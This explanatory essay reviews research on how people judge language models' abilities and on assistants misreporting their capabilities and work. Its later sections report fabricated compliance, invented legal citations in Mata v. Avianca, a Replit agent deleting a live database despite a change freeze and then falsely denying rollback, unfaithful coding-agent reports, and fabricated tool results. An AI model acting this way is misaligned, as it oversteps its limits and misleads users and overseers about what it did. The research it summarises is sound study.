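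Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected what people did. They gave 604 new participants eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, along with replies from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were correct. Half of the correct replies contradicted themselves, as did half of the incorrect ones. Participants relied on Theta, meaning they gave the same answer it did, 76 percent of the time without a video, 75 percent after the machine video, 74 percent after the tool video and 77 percent after the companion video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

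The one exception involved replies that contradicted themselves. Overall, people relied on these less than on consistent replies (62 percent versus 85 percent), and those who had watched the machine video relied on them least, at 57 percent. Chen and colleagues think this video may have made people more vigilant. That seems right, but half of the contradictory replies had the correct answer, so distrusting them more would not by itself have made anyone more accurate.

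Use also lowered people's ratings of five cognitive capacities. In the companion group, these ratings averaged 5.83 among people who had not yet worked with Theta and 5.41 among those who had. Theta was unusually unreliable, though, and a better system might have left a better impression. Ratings of the same capacities also fell between the first study and the second, from 5.58 to 5.22, although models were improving at the time.

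These measures are still rather indirect for someone deciding whether to use a model. A person can agree that language models can "reason about things" without knowing which scheduling problems one will solve. Neither research team asked people to predict a model's success on particular tasks, so neither could measure calibration. Their results suggest that human-like cues and descriptions reliably change how human a model seems, but have a smaller or inconsistent effect on trust and reliance.

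### The case for human terms

Even so, practitioners need not drop words such as "wants" and "knows". The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes this "intentional stance" as a strategy for prediction and explanation. Dennett contrasted it with a physical stance, which looks at causal mechanisms, and a design stance, which looks at what a thing is for. Chen and colleagues based their three videos on these three stances.

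When a programming assistant's latest change makes a test fail, nobody can work out its next step by hand from billions of weights, and knowing that it is designed to write code doesn't narrow the possibilities much. But someone who treats it as wanting the test to pass will expect it to try another change and run the test again. They will also think to check whether it has altered the test instead of fixing the program. Thinking of the assistant as wanting something makes the user more careful here, and it doesn't require deciding whether the assistant feels anything. Psychologists distinguish attributing agency, such as planning, from attributing experience, such as pain. Lemoine's mistake was to treat evidence of agency as evidence of experience.

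The squirrel interviews also fit this view. A reader who thought of GPT-3 as an improvising actor, accepting whatever part the other player offers, would have predicted its replies very well, but one who thought of it as a witness describing its own life would have predicted them badly. Both descriptions compare GPT-3 to a person, so describing a model in human terms is not misleading in itself.

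Refusing to describe models in human terms can also hide real abilities. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, for instance by having memorized the answers, but they are slower to accept that a competent model can fail. People do accept this about human beings, such as a student who does badly on a test because of nerves.

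Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, without asking it a question. The second method often gives better results because the first also requires the model to express a judgement about grammar. A person in a chat can use only the first, so a wrong answer may lead them to underestimate the model's command of grammar.

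In another study, humans did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. A model may also fail because it was allowed too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to work out from a sentence about making lamps whether the glow sticks or the jars were too big. It favoured the wrong answer after a few rounds of internal processing and switched to the right one after more rounds. The model wrote out no reasoning between rounds. This is also evidence against the assumption, criticized by Ibrahim and Cheng, that a language model must reason in natural language.

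Millière and Rathkopf call the second form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a human. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, however strange the method, unlike a table of memorized sums, which fails on any sum it doesn't contain. On this view, human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but a model needn't match them in every detail.

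The weakness of this argument is that almost any failure can be blamed on the conditions. For example, researchers disagree about letter puzzles in which models do well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Some conclude that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Others reply that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models did badly without a programming tool. The second explanation is convincing only if the models recover when they get the tool, and if counting is separate from the ability in question. Even then, performance matters in practice, because a company whose assistant has no such tool gets the wrong answers, whatever the model could have done under ideal conditions.

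### Evidence that would decide

The disagreement is mostly about prediction, so an experiment could settle much of it. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a description of a model in human terms, a description of its mechanism, or only its average score. They would then show everyone a few of the model's answers and ask how likely the model is to get each of a hundred new tasks right. The calibration error and AUC of these predictions would show which description, if either, helped people predict better than the average score alone.

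The most informative tasks would be those where the descriptions lead people to expect different behavior, such as leading questions, or the scrambled-alphabet puzzle with and without the programming tool. The effect on people's predictions may well differ from term to term. For example, "it is trying to pass the test" could improve predictions about programming, while "it is telling me how it feels" could make predictions about an interview worse.

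Predictions about behaviour cannot show why a model succeeds or fails, so Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to combine careful behavioural experiments with studies of a model's internal mechanisms. They cite work on small networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers found that a network could contain a general method while memorized answers still interfered with it, which kept its scores on new sums poor until further training removed those answers. Anyone judging the network by its scores alone would have concluded that it hadn't learned to add.

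## How people extend a few answers to many tasks

People who have seen a language model answer a few questions have to guess how well it will answer others. An office manager who sees an assistant summarize three meetings well may let it answer customers' emails too, without testing it on any. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) developed a way to measure such guesses. They point out that people choose which questions to give a general-purpose model based on what they believe it can do.

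### How a better model can do worse in use

An ordinary test has a fixed set of questions, and a model's score on it is Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x)), where p(x) is the share of question x in the test, f(x) is the model's answer, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In use, the questions come from people who already have some opinion of the model, so Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions that people give to model f. Human-deployed performance is Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x)), the fraction of those questions that the model gets right.

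A person's belief b(x|f) is the probability they assign to model f answering question x correctly. After they see the model's answer to another question, x′, this belief becomes b(x|x′, f), which is the human generalization function. A cautious user might give the model only questions for which b is above 90 percent.

In the paper's example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions, of which 40 are arithmetic, 30 single-variable calculus and 30 multivariable calculus. After a short trial, the user rightly concludes that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, gives it those 40 questions, and gets 40 right answers. The user sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do mathematics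 in general, gives it all 100 questions, and gets 70 right answers. Human-deployed performance, the share of correct answers on the questions the user chose to give each model, is 100 percent for the weaker model and 70 percent for the stronger one, although the weaker one would have scored only 40 percent on all 100 questions.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this kind, provided the stronger one gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one at least one right. The proof relies on a user who gives the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real users are not that unlucky, so the proof does not show how often reversals happen.

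A reversal doesn't always hurt the user, either. In the example, the stronger model still gives 70 right answers and the weaker one gives 40. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts c points, the user gets 70 − 30c points from the stronger model and 40 from the weaker one, so the two are equal when c is 1. If errors are easy to spot and c is 0.2, the user gets 64 points from the stronger model. If c is 3, the user gets −20. A user who knew about the gap in single-variable calculus would get 70 points from the stronger model for any value of c.

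### What changes people's minds

To find out how people generalize, the researchers surveyed workers on Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 judgments, 492 of which were majority verdicts from at least eight people.

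When the researchers paired questions at random, most people gave the same estimate before and after, which is reasonable, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The team then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. The final dataset therefore contains many more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.

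BERT predicted these changes fairly well. Its AUC on new pairs was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right, so people's generalizations depend on what the questions are about. Changes were also more likely after a wrong answer. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted probability of a change averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random questions because of how the researchers chose the training pairs, but the same difference appears in the survey responses.

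The difficulty of a question also affected how people generalised from the answer. BERT predicted that people would hardly change their view of a model's ability in complex chemistry if it correctly answered a basic question about colour, but would change it if the answer was wrong. One participant explained a revised estimate by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

This reasoning works better for people than for models. In a small side study on school chemistry and logic puzzles, participants predicted other people's answers more accurately than models' answers, although the human answers came from only 15 people. In one case, the reasoning failed with Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model correctly tracked a player, Claire, through a series of position swaps in a football match. Participants who saw this became more confident that it could do the same for her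 teammate Alice in a nearly identical problem, but it got that problem wrong.

### GPT-4 at two thresholds

Vafa and colleagues next compared people's expectations with eight models' actual answers. For each pair of questions they computed yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the belief and y is 1 if the model got the second question right and 0 otherwise. They then averaged these scores and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. The table shows four of the eight models.

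| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched expectations best at the 50 percent threshold and worst at 99 percent, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reported that simpler models "outperformed" GPT-4 in those situations, but didn't give the size of the gap. The gap between first and last was 0.013 at the 99 percent threshold, compared with 0.103 at 50 percent. The 0.013 figure came from a sample of 500 question pairs and was given without a margin of error.

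At the 99 percent threshold, wrong answers count so heavily that the score is almost exactly the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong, where b is the chance people would have given it of answering correctly. All eight models score near 0.38 or 0.39, so people would have given them, on average, slightly more than a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. A user who insisted on 99 percent would have kept most such questions away from any of the models, but the score doesn't simulate that decision because it only averages beliefs.

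The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's estimates, and the survey never named a model. People could therefore be more confident in GPT-4 than in Alpaca only because it got more of the first questions right, which also raised expectations for the questions it later got wrong. Real users know which model they are using and may have heard about its weaknesses. The survey is good evidence that people generalize in a regular way from single answers, but weak evidence that better models are worse in high-stakes use.

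### Judging a model by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute part of this pattern to what they call human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI.

The assumption matters because people judge ability by the difficulty of the tasks someone solves or fails. Suppose a strong student solves 99 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90 and 10 percent. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one answer. If the student fails an easy problem, the probability that the student is strong drops from 50 to 9 percent (0.01 / 0.11). Failing a hard problem lowers it only to 31 percent. Solving a hard problem raises it to 86 percent, while solving an easy one raises it only to 52 percent. This reasoning is correct as long as the same problems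 are easy or hard for everyone. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people judge a task's difficulty for an AI as λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its real difficulty for the AI), with λ between 0 and 1. The larger λ is, the more they judge the AI as they would a student.

The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, based on GPT-3.5, solved 82 percent of them. It failed about one in five whether people found the problems easy or hard, and how hard people found a problem explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in its results. The 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80 percent was nearly right, but they made the error described earlier, expecting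 ChatGPT to fail more often on problems that people find harder.

Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate for another. For every 10 points harder the first problem was for humans, a success raised their estimates by 1.6 points more, and a failure lowered them by 0.8 points less. Both effects are consistent with human projection, though the second is small. Revising estimates this way can't help people predict a model whose results are unrelated to human difficulty.

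### Two tests of what people do

A second experiment tested whether more evidence corrects these beliefs. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a math problem to a random human or an AI, and after each choice they saw whether the problem had been solved. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. Humans solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

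Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI to 59 people as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They presented it to 58 others as a "black box", with instructions that made no reference to a person. At the end, 34 percent of the Morgan group and 15 percent of the black-box group overused the AI by giving it both kinds of problem (p = 0.016), while 55 percent and 73 percent, respectively, chose the best policy (p = 0.046). In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group also overused the AI less, but did not choose the best policy more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems' school levels in the second sample. The effect on overuse is therefore better supported than the effect on choosing the best policy.

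In their theory, someone who projects completely never settles on using the AI for only one kind of problem, because success on one kind seems to prove ability on the other. Most participants did settle on one kind, even with Morgan, so complete projection describes them poorly. Overusing the AI also did fairly little harm here. On the 20 problems of the final decision, the best policy would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone. Never using the AI would therefore lose more than three times as many correct answers as always using it. Someone who never uses the AI also gets no evidence that could change their mind.

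The researchers then studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it typically gives a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, one useless answer would explain where in the car to install the seat, and another would recommend baby food. A person might make the first mistake but would be unlikely to make the second.

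In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful conversations with Dewey and then two useless ones. In the useless conversations, one group saw reasonable misunderstandings and the other saw strange ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. The strange errors lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. When offered a link to either Dewey or a set of parenting articles, 49 percent of the group that saw reasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of the group that saw strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the reasonable-error group (about 15 people) and 1.3 percent of the strange-error group (about 6 people) used Dewey.

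Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which users generally rate as very useful, so strange errors can scare people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because someone who knows little about a system needs some assumption to start from. Judging each task separately would avoid the error, but people would take much longer to learn what the system can do.

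### More than one answer, and more than crowdworkers

Vafa and colleagues studied what people infer from a single answer, but people see many answers in a chat. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) extended this work with a different method. Their 240 American participants used one simulated assistant for ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel and 90 percent for pictures. They varied the order of the tasks and showed participants the correct answer after every round.

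Participants learned from this feedback, but about half as fast as they should have according to probability theory. For example, someone who expects 70 percent accuracy and gives this expectation as much weight as four observed answers should lower the estimate by 0.7 / (4 + 1), or 14 percentage points, after one failure. A typical participant would have lowered it by about 7. Ordinary users may learn even more slowly, because they seldom see the right answer after the model responds.

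Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the assistant started the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which is too strict, because a user can reasonably suspect that an assistant that fails most grammar questions has other faults. Here, though, the carry-over misled people, since accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. These findings are compatible with the survey, in which most answers changed nothing, because one exam answer is weak evidence about another subject, while ten rounds with an assistant can leave a general impression.

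All of these experiments used members of the public, not practitioners. A programmer who works with the same model every day has more evidence and more reason to learn from it, and Rambachan suggested to MIT that people might improve simply through experience. But familiarity doesn't guarantee accurate expectations. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew more about AI started out with slightly higher expectations, whatever the task. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 field experiment in which access to GPT-4 made highly trained management consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within the model's abilities.

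### The jagged frontier

The usual name for uneven ability, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from the consultants' experiment, in which AI greatly improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness from earlier research, such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain tests and accuracy falling when a model reasons for longer.

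Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to explain why such unevenness can persist as models improve. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 80 percent of the way on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who tolerates at most 6 metres should stay off the bridge, unless they can see which spans are short and use only those. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80 percent of the way on the longer spans, but every span is now within the 6-metre limit. So a model can remain as uneven as before and still become good enough that users no longer need to know where it is weak. That depends on what they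 can tolerate and on the new pylons being evenly spread, which real training does not ensure.

Current models have improved greatly in this respect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The prompts came in families of four close variants, and the researchers also computed how often a model would get all four right four times each. The top five averaged 85.8 percent on this stricter measure, and one of the other models scored 18.6 percent. These numbers overstate how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People solved 90.8 percent of the original prompts.

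The best models' failures cluster in certain families, while most of the others are solid. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time failed at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time (0.97 to the power of 16), well below the actual figure of 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, although only 58 percent of the prompts contained a picture. So a user who has seen an assistant solve hard mathematics still has reason to check what it says about a photograph. In early 2025, by contrast, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that almost every leading model made errors on almost every simple test, even after the researchers had removed faulty questions.

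Clustered failures are easier to learn, but people may not guess where the clusters are. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that human difficulty partly predicted models' performance on word puzzles, unlike on the mathematics problems of 2023. But the models missed some words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92 percent of the time. Different models tended to struggle with the same puzzles, so experience with one model may predict another's performance better than human difficulty does. Kelly and colleagues measured whether people could solve their prompts but did not test whether people could predict the models' answers. Repeating Vafa and colleagues' survey with current models would show whether people's expectations have improved along with the models.

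Practitioners also generalize from short tasks to long ones. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields and found that even leading models damaged an average of 25 percent of a document's content. The errors were rare but severe, and they accumulated without warning. A lawyer who checks the first few edits to a contract may therefore find nothing wrong and hand over the rest, even though damage becomes more likely as the document and the job get longer.

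## When an assistant misreports its abilities or its work

Users often take an assistant's word for what it can do and what it has just done. A reply such as "I've read the page you linked" looks the same whether or not any software opened the page. If the reply is false, the user is left with a false belief about the assistant and no particular reason to doubt it.

The most detailed record of such exchanges comes from programming chats. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026) draws on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that anonymous users held between April 2023 and May 2024 with a free chatbot running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot's configuration is also public, so the researchers knew which abilities it lacked. The software sent the model only the conversation and a few settings.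 The chatbot could not open web pages, run code, receive files or produce anything but text, and it kept nothing from one session to the next.

### Requests for missing abilities

The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models flagged those in which a user might be assuming a missing ability, and the researchers read the flagged ones by hand. After they removed duplicates and conversations with text in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of those contained such a request. That is about 4 percent of the starting set, but the true share is probably higher because the automatic screening may have missed some.

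The researchers sorted the requests into eight types. The largest, internet access (221 conversations), covers requests to read a link or to write a program for a web page the chatbot could not see. People also used the chatbot as a calculator (algebra, 85), asked it to run a program (code execution, 84), or wanted a picture, chart, sound or other non-text output (62). The other four types were rare. Users referred to an earlier chat as if the chatbot could recall it (session memory, 8), asked it to do something on their own computer (local machine access, 7), expected it to know the latest version of some software (continuous training, 6), or typed "clear" as if that would wipe the conversation (clear session, 5). A few conversations fell under more than one type.

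Algebra differs from the other requests because a language model can often do sums without a calculator. O'Brien and colleagues, who did not grade the answers, counted the algebra requests because the users seemed to expect a calculating device, which is a misconception about how the system works.

### Five kinds of reply

The clearest reply was a refusal. When asked to read a web page, the chatbot might answer that it was "not able to browse the internet". But even a refusal could mislead. In one conversation, the chatbot refused to collect data from a website, saying that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, so the user didn't learn that it lacked the ability.

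In other cases the chatbot qualified its answers. It wrote programs for web pages it had never seen, made up names for the pages' elements, and added that the real names would depend on the site. At other times it switched to a different task. A user who asked for 56 to the power of 79 times 9,206 got a Python script, asked what Python would print, and only then learned that the chatbot had no way to run the script.

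The fourth kind of reply is fabricated compliance, in which an assistant claims to have done something it could not or did not do. One user wrote, "remind me to call Mr [name] in 2 days". The chatbot replied that it had set a reminder for two in the afternoon and would remind the user then. It had no calendar and no way to start a conversation, and the user would not find that out until the call was due.

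In the last kind of reply, the chatbot attempts the task without mentioning the limitation. In what looks like a physics assignment, it calculated the Earth's effective temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero. The usual answer is about 255 kelvin. The user went on to the next problem.

Some conversations mixed these types. One user gave eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a script and, without running it, printed an "Output" section with two combinations. Both do add up to 389 (30 + 105 + 248 + 6, for example), but each includes a number that was not on the user's list, so checking only the addition would not reveal the error. Another user asked several times to see the contents of a log file that existed only as a placeholder name in one of the chatbot's examples. The chatbot explained this at first, but after more requests it made up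 an example file, a script to read it and the script's output. Repeated requests can therefore lead a chatbot to stop correctly refusing and falsely claim to have done what the user asked.

### Why people kept asking for web pages

The researchers searched the replies for explicit refusals, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access", and found at least one in 30.7 percent of the 450 conversations. The search misses gentler hints, so the share with some kind of correction is higher. They also used scrambled internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users, to see who made the same kind of request in more than one conversation.

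| Missing ability | Conversations | Explicit refusal | Users who asked again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 221 | 25.3% | 18% (26 of 144) |
| Algebra | 85 | 25.9% | 9% (7 of 77) |
| Code execution | 84 | 35.7% | 10% (7 of 70) |
| Non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% (0 of 62) |

Refusals were most common where an answer was hardest to fake. A program that produces only text cannot show a picture. It sometimes supplied a link to one instead, but users could see at once if the link was dead. A summary of a web page is easy to make up, and the person who asks for one has often not read the page. As early as April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that chatbots could invent the entire content of a web address and that he saw this "catching people out every day".

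O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations for the repeated requests. The first is that people learn from failures they can see. Someone who asks for a picture and gets none stops asking, while someone who gets a plausible summary of a link never finds out that the chatbot did not open it. The second is that people whose requests visibly fail leave and disappear from the logs, while those who receive a convincing fabrication come back. This would also be bad news for developers, because it would mean that fabrication helps to keep the users it misleads. The logs fit both explanations, and separating them would require knowing what people did after they stopped using the chatbot.

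There are other reasons for caution. For algebra, code execution and non-text output, the researchers left out users who seemed content with a Python script, which raises the refusal rates for those three codes. This can't fully explain the differences in refusal rates, since refusals were about as rare for algebra as for web access. The samples are also small. Even if nearly 5 percent of people who wanted pictures tended to ask again, a sample of 62 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. Those 62 people also used the chatbot less than others, although the difference between codes remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

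More fundamentally, people whose requests appear in a log may not have expected to get what they asked for. Some were probably testing the chatbot. Others seem to have pasted in their homework, including the line that asked for a chart or a screenshot. The researchers marked 31 percent of the algebra conversations and 27 percent of the non-text ones as possible coursework. For these reasons, they call the misconceptions "potential."

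### New abilities, old mechanism

Many of the 450 requests would succeed today. OpenAI offered paying ChatGPT users a tool for running Python in July 2023 and later made it a standard feature, so while WildChat was collecting its logs, the same request could work in one chat window and be impossible in another. The main assistants can now search the web, run code and make images, and some keep notes between chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a category for assistants that misstate their own abilities, which excludes internet search because assistants can do it. Its examples of false claims are physical actions, access to private data and promises to keep a secret. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) used fictional messages about violence between people to examine assistants' false claims that they can protect people. It did not test whether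 such claims affect users.

But not every product has these tools, and tools can fail. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) had models call a tool in 1,024 test cases and made every result unusable. In 14.1 percent of the replies, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined by citing a nonexistent policy or limitation. This never happened when the tool returned an explicit error, but the rate rose as high as 45.3 percent when the tool reported success and the value was missing, corrupted or out of date. The pattern resembles the one in the WildChat logs, except that here the failure was hidden from the model as well as from the user. None of the nine software frameworks that Sethi and colleagues reviewed included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

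Fabricated tool use sometimes results from the software that runs the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs that went wrong without the model using any tool. In 462 of the 469 such runs by commercial models, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in one response. Nothing in the setup made it stop and wait after the request. The software checked for a final answer first and ended the run before the tool could start, so the user got the model's guess at the tool's result. Across 13 models, some of them fairly old, the share of faulty runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0 to 42.5 percent. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs with this software and 93.5 percent with a different interface, so these figures reflect the software as well as the model.

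### Invented cases and a deleted database

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the American lawsuit mentioned earlier, lawyers for a man suing an airline over a personal injury cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court could not find the decisions and ordered copies. According to Wikipedia's article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, ChatGPT told the lawyers that the cases "indeed exist" and were in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases. The lawyers then submitted purported copies of nearly all of them.

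One lawyer had searched for some of the cases himself without success. The law firm Proskauer quotes him as saying he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He took ChatGPT for a search tool, so the second question seemed like a check. But ChatGPT had no access to the databases it named. It produced its assurance the same way it had produced the cases, by continuing the conversation, which by then presented the cases as real.

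In 2023 Judge Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, ordered the lawyers to pay $5,000 because they had stood by the fake cases after the court questioned them. He pointed out in his order that fake decisions waste the other side's time and money. They also spread easily. According to a footnote, the attorneys who defended the lawyers against the sanctions accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

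The second incident involved an agent, an assistant that acts through tools. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to his posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent then told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

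In this case the false report made the product look less capable than it was. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost data that a standard function could recover. He told Fortune he would challenge such a statement in future. Most of the details come from his own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Masad said the company would keep test and live databases apart and improve its rollback function.

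The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and destroyed months of work in seconds. Many reports quoted this as an explanation of the deletion. But Lemkin had pressed the agent hard, as Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* pointed out, and had even asked it to write an apology to Replit's support team. Such a conversation is likely to produce an apology that blames panic, whatever caused the deletion. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, warns that anyone who asks a chatbot about itself is "beginning a creative writing exercise".

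### How a model adds and how it describes adding

A model's account of its own work can be wrong even on a trivial task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method that follows some of the computation inside the model as it produces an answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

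The model gave the right answer but wrongly explained how it got there. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. Its training text contains many explanations of sums written by people, so it learned to produce similar ones. But it also had to get sums right without writing out any steps, so it developed its own method, which no text describes. When asked about its method, the model gives the kind of explanation it learned from people, which may not match its actual computation.

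The same team found more troubling cases. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had run a calculation, but the team found no trace of one. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. Its written steps did match its computation on an easier problem, the square root of 0.64. The team's method captures only part of what happens inside the model, even for short prompts, so a missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one.

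This finding applies less directly to reports of finished work. The addition left no written record for the model to consult, but when an agent runs a test or moves a file, the command and its result usually become part of the text the model reads before it writes its report. The report could therefore in principle be accurate, and anyone with access to the log can check it.

### Reports by coding agents in 2026

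More capable models still have this problem. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report on an early version of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model than GPT-4, which found that it frequently fabricated actions and justified them at length when users confronted it. The best evidence from 2026 comes from agents that write software. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 22.6 percent of them, the agent had misreported its own work. These corrections and objections became less frequent overall between September 2024 and April 2026, but the share that involved false reports grew.

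These two trends can cancel out. Suppose developers object 80 times per 100 sessions in one period and 60 times in the next, while the share of those objections that concern false reports rises from 20 to 25 percent. Objections to false reports then fall only from 16 to 15 per 100 sessions. Assistants also sometimes understate what can be done, as happened at Replit. One agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for it.

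Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that a developer noticed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked each claim in 435 reports from one of the same collections of sessions against the record of what the agent had done (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). In 162 of the reports (37 percent), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. One researcher made these judgements and another verified them. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the figure may not hold for companies' private projects. They also date from early 2026, before the release of the strongest current models.

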